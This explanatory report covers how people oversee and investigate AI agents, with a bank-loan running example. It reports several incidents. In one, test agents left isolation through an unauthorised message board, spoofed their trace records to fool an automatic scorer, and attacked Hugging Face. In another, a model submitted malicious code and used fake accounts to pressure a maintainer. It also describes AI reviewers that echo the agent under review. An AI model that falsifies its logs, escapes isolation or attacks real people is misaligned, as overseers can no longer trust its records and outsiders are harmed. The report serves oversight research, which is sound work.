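- *Alignment will make oversight unnecessary*, because developers will train agents to act as people intend. They reply that nobody has achieved this yet, and that training on people's ratings is a poor route to it if the raters prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Two incidents in July 2026, described below, support them on the first point.

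Some of their remedies also apply to ordinary AI advice, such as having people decide before they see the AI's answer, planting errors and practising without AI. Others are specific to agents. The bank could specify which actions the agent may take alone. It could let the agent finish a unit of work, such as collecting all the documents, before showing the officer the whole batch. A simple program could check facts that need no judgement, such as the age of a credit file. The person who approves an action should not benefit from approving it, which is difficult at a bank where each completed file counts towards the officer's target.

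Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the overseer. If an agent's runs become longer and more complex but the officer's review time stays the same, she has probably stopped checking properly. Like the record of officers' screen time, this monitoring is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend combining several remedies, but their position paper includes no trial of the combination.

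### Naming the step that went wrong

If the officer approves the refusal, the auditor has to find step 14 afterwards. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this. It contains 184 records of failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, human experts marked the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

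Later that year, a method called Abduct, Act, Predict prompted the model to work out what would have happened if a suspected step had gone differently. It identified the right step in 47% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 29% of runs by more complex, hand-built ones. Both tests used models that are now more than a year old, and current models may do much better.

The benchmark treats the experts' labels as correct, so it doesn't measure how well people find faults. Its definition of the decisive error can also be awkward to apply. The man would have been accepted if the agent had either waited for the bureau's server at step 14 or checked the file's date at step 290. Step 14 is the decisive error by definition, but the bank may prefer to fix step 290, because a check on dates would catch old files whatever their source.

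### What investigators can reach

Even a skilled investigator is limited by the evidence available. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a model for investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong. The model divides an investigation into collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting evidence, and describes how each phase changes with the investigator's access to the system. The paper's running example is a fictional financial firm whose AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

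| Investigator | Access | What they can examine | Conclusion in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that developed the model | White box | Weights, training data and everything below, if the firm shares it | Tampered training examples caused the steering (high confidence) |
| Firm that uses the agent | Grey box | Instructions, logs, traces and stored documents | The stored documents alone don't explain it (medium confidence) |
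| Regulator | Black box | Inputs, outputs and timing | The agent behaved harmfully, cause unclear (low confidence) |

Some evidence also disappears quickly. The model's input text at a given step is lost when the request ends, unless the software logs it. The documents that an agent searches last longer, but people update them. The weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them. Whoever first notices the harm therefore often cannot get the evidence that could best explain the incident. The developer may also have updated the model by the time a regulator investigates, which is why Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable record that ties each output to the exact version and settings that produced it.

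The model is a useful checklist, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated it on a range of real investigations. The confidence levels in the table come from an invented case, and they also depend on the question being asked. For example, the bank has only grey-box access, but its trace is enough to prove that the agent used an old credit file, and access to the weights would add nothing. But the bank might need the developer's help to find out why the agent chose the saved copy instead of trying the server again.

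### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

An incident at OpenAI shows how much an investigation can reveal about what AI agents did. In July 2026, the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days.

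METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 traces that included the agents' reasoning text. Many traces ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Even if the traces had averaged only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 34 years to read them all.

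The researchers first had to check whether they had the right records. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 traces, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could miss agents that had helped in other ways, so OpenAI later supplied 1,196 traces from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The traces also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

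Some of the records were false. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their traces, and they developed a way to make the trace show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 traces, or about 7%. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Records of tool calls are therefore good evidence only if the agent can't access the software that makes them. Protecting the log against later changes wouldn't have helped, because these entries were false when they were first recorded.

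The investigation could establish less about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Their reasoning text suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks had a reason to look for a way to cheat. But OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the researchers couldn't run it to test whether agents with solvable tasks would have behaved differently. The agreed scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

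OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR, whose access depends on companies' goodwill, also admits that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls.

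### Replaying an incident

According to The Decoder, METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. "Motive" here means whatever in the agent's training and situation led to the behaviour. A trace contains the reasons an agent wrote down, but as with other explanations, researchers have to change the situation to test whether those reasons influenced its behaviour.

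The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident of its own. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

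The trace showed what the model had done. It also showed that the model had reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, which appeared to excuse its behaviour. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and varied the conditions. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

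If the model had attacked because it took the people for simulations, being told they were real should have made a difference. The stated reason therefore probably didn't determine the behaviour. The model may also have disbelieved what it was told, and in the replays it would have been right, because the targets there were simulated. Researchers can't safely rule this out by letting a model attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

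Researchers can also disagree about what replays show. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Separating the two explanations would require replays that the models can't recognise as tests.

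The bank's case is easier to investigate because the bank can replay an application without endangering anyone. Suppose the auditor suspects that the agent used the saved file because its instructions set a time limit. She could run the application 100 times with the limit and 100 times without it, with the bureau's server switched off each time. If the agent used the saved file in 60 runs with the limit and 20 without, the limit would account for a difference of 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 52). She would need to use the same model version. Any mention of the time limit in the original trace would be a reason to run this test, but it wouldn't prove that the limit was the cause.

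### AI reviewers and their mistakes

No one could have read METR's traces unaided, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents found relevant passages in days, but they also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces.

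The AI reviewers' summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action. The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A reviewer built on another company's model would be less likely to have the same blind spots, though it could have its own.

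The results also depended on how the researchers worded the question. At least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their traces under a strict definition, compared with about 50% under looser ones. A bank that asks an AI reviewer how many runs "ignored a warning" would have to define that phrase carefully and then read some of the cases itself.

An AI reviewer can also miss incidents because it never examines the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company used an AI agent to find the tests that might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 traces and reported three incidents. The agent had missed a set of traces that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million traces for signs of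 internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test. A scan that caught only 80% of incidents would still have a 41% chance of finding all four.

A bank would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain a fault, and an AI reviewer flags 45 of them along with 95 sound ones. The auditor then reads 140 traces instead of 1,000. To check for missed faults, she could read 100 of the 860 unflagged runs. But only five of those 860 contain a fault, so more than half the time she would find none and might conclude that the AI reviewer misses nothing. Planting faults would be a better check. If the bank added 100 faulty runs and the AI reviewer caught 90, its true detection rate for faults of that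 kind would probably be between 84% and 96%.

Another way to reduce reading is to look for patterns across many runs. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a display for people who oversee an AI system that writes research papers on its own. The display groups 103 papers by topic, colours them by review score and shows which weaknesses occur together. The lower-scoring papers more often had poor comparisons with earlier methods and too little statistical checking, which suggests a fault in the system rather than in individual papers.

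However, an AI reviewer gave the scores, and about three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores do little to help a reader choose which papers to look at. The display also uses finished papers, not traces. A similar display at the bank might show that 40 refusals on the same morning relied on saved files, but only if someone had extracted the source of each file from the traces.

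### Testing how people read traces

None of this work measures how many faults people find with one kind of trace display compared with another. A trial could give reviewers closed loan runs, some with a fault at a known step, and randomly assign them to see

- the full trace;
- a summary written by an AI system;
- the same summary, with each statement linked to the step it describes;
- a list of tool calls and results, with automatic warnings about failed requests and old data.

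The researchers would count a fault as found only if the reviewer named the right step and what was wrong with it. They would then divide the number of faults found by the hours spent. This rate accounts for reading time, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose one run in ten has a fault. A reviewer who reads full traces spends over four hours on each and finds 90% of the faults in them. Another reads summaries, spends six minutes on each and finds 30%. The second reviewer finds about 14 times as many faults per hour, yet misses most of the faults in the runs she reviews. Her method may be better for a risk team looking for common problems, but it would be wrong for a man whose refusal involved one of the 70% of faults she misses.

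The trial should therefore also report the share of faults found and the number of false alarms. Some of the summaries should leave out the fault or misdescribe it, as METR's AI reviewers sometimes did, to test whether links back to the trace lead people to notice. The researchers would need about 100 faulty runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of faults found, if all the results were independent. Twenty reviewers with ten faulty runs each would allow for differences between reviewers. In the full-trace group, even 20 runs would take two working weeks at four hours a run, so the researchers might have to use shorter traces for all four groups.

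Testing for approval fatigue requires a longer trial with the agent running. For two months, the bank could ask some officers to approve 20 actions per application and others two, and plant a few harmful requests in a test copy of the system. If the officers with 20 requests catch most of the harmful ones in the first week but few in the eighth, the bank would have evidence that the requests themselves wear people down. If they miss as many in the first week as in the eighth, fatigue isn't the explanation, and the officers may never have had enough information to judge the requests.
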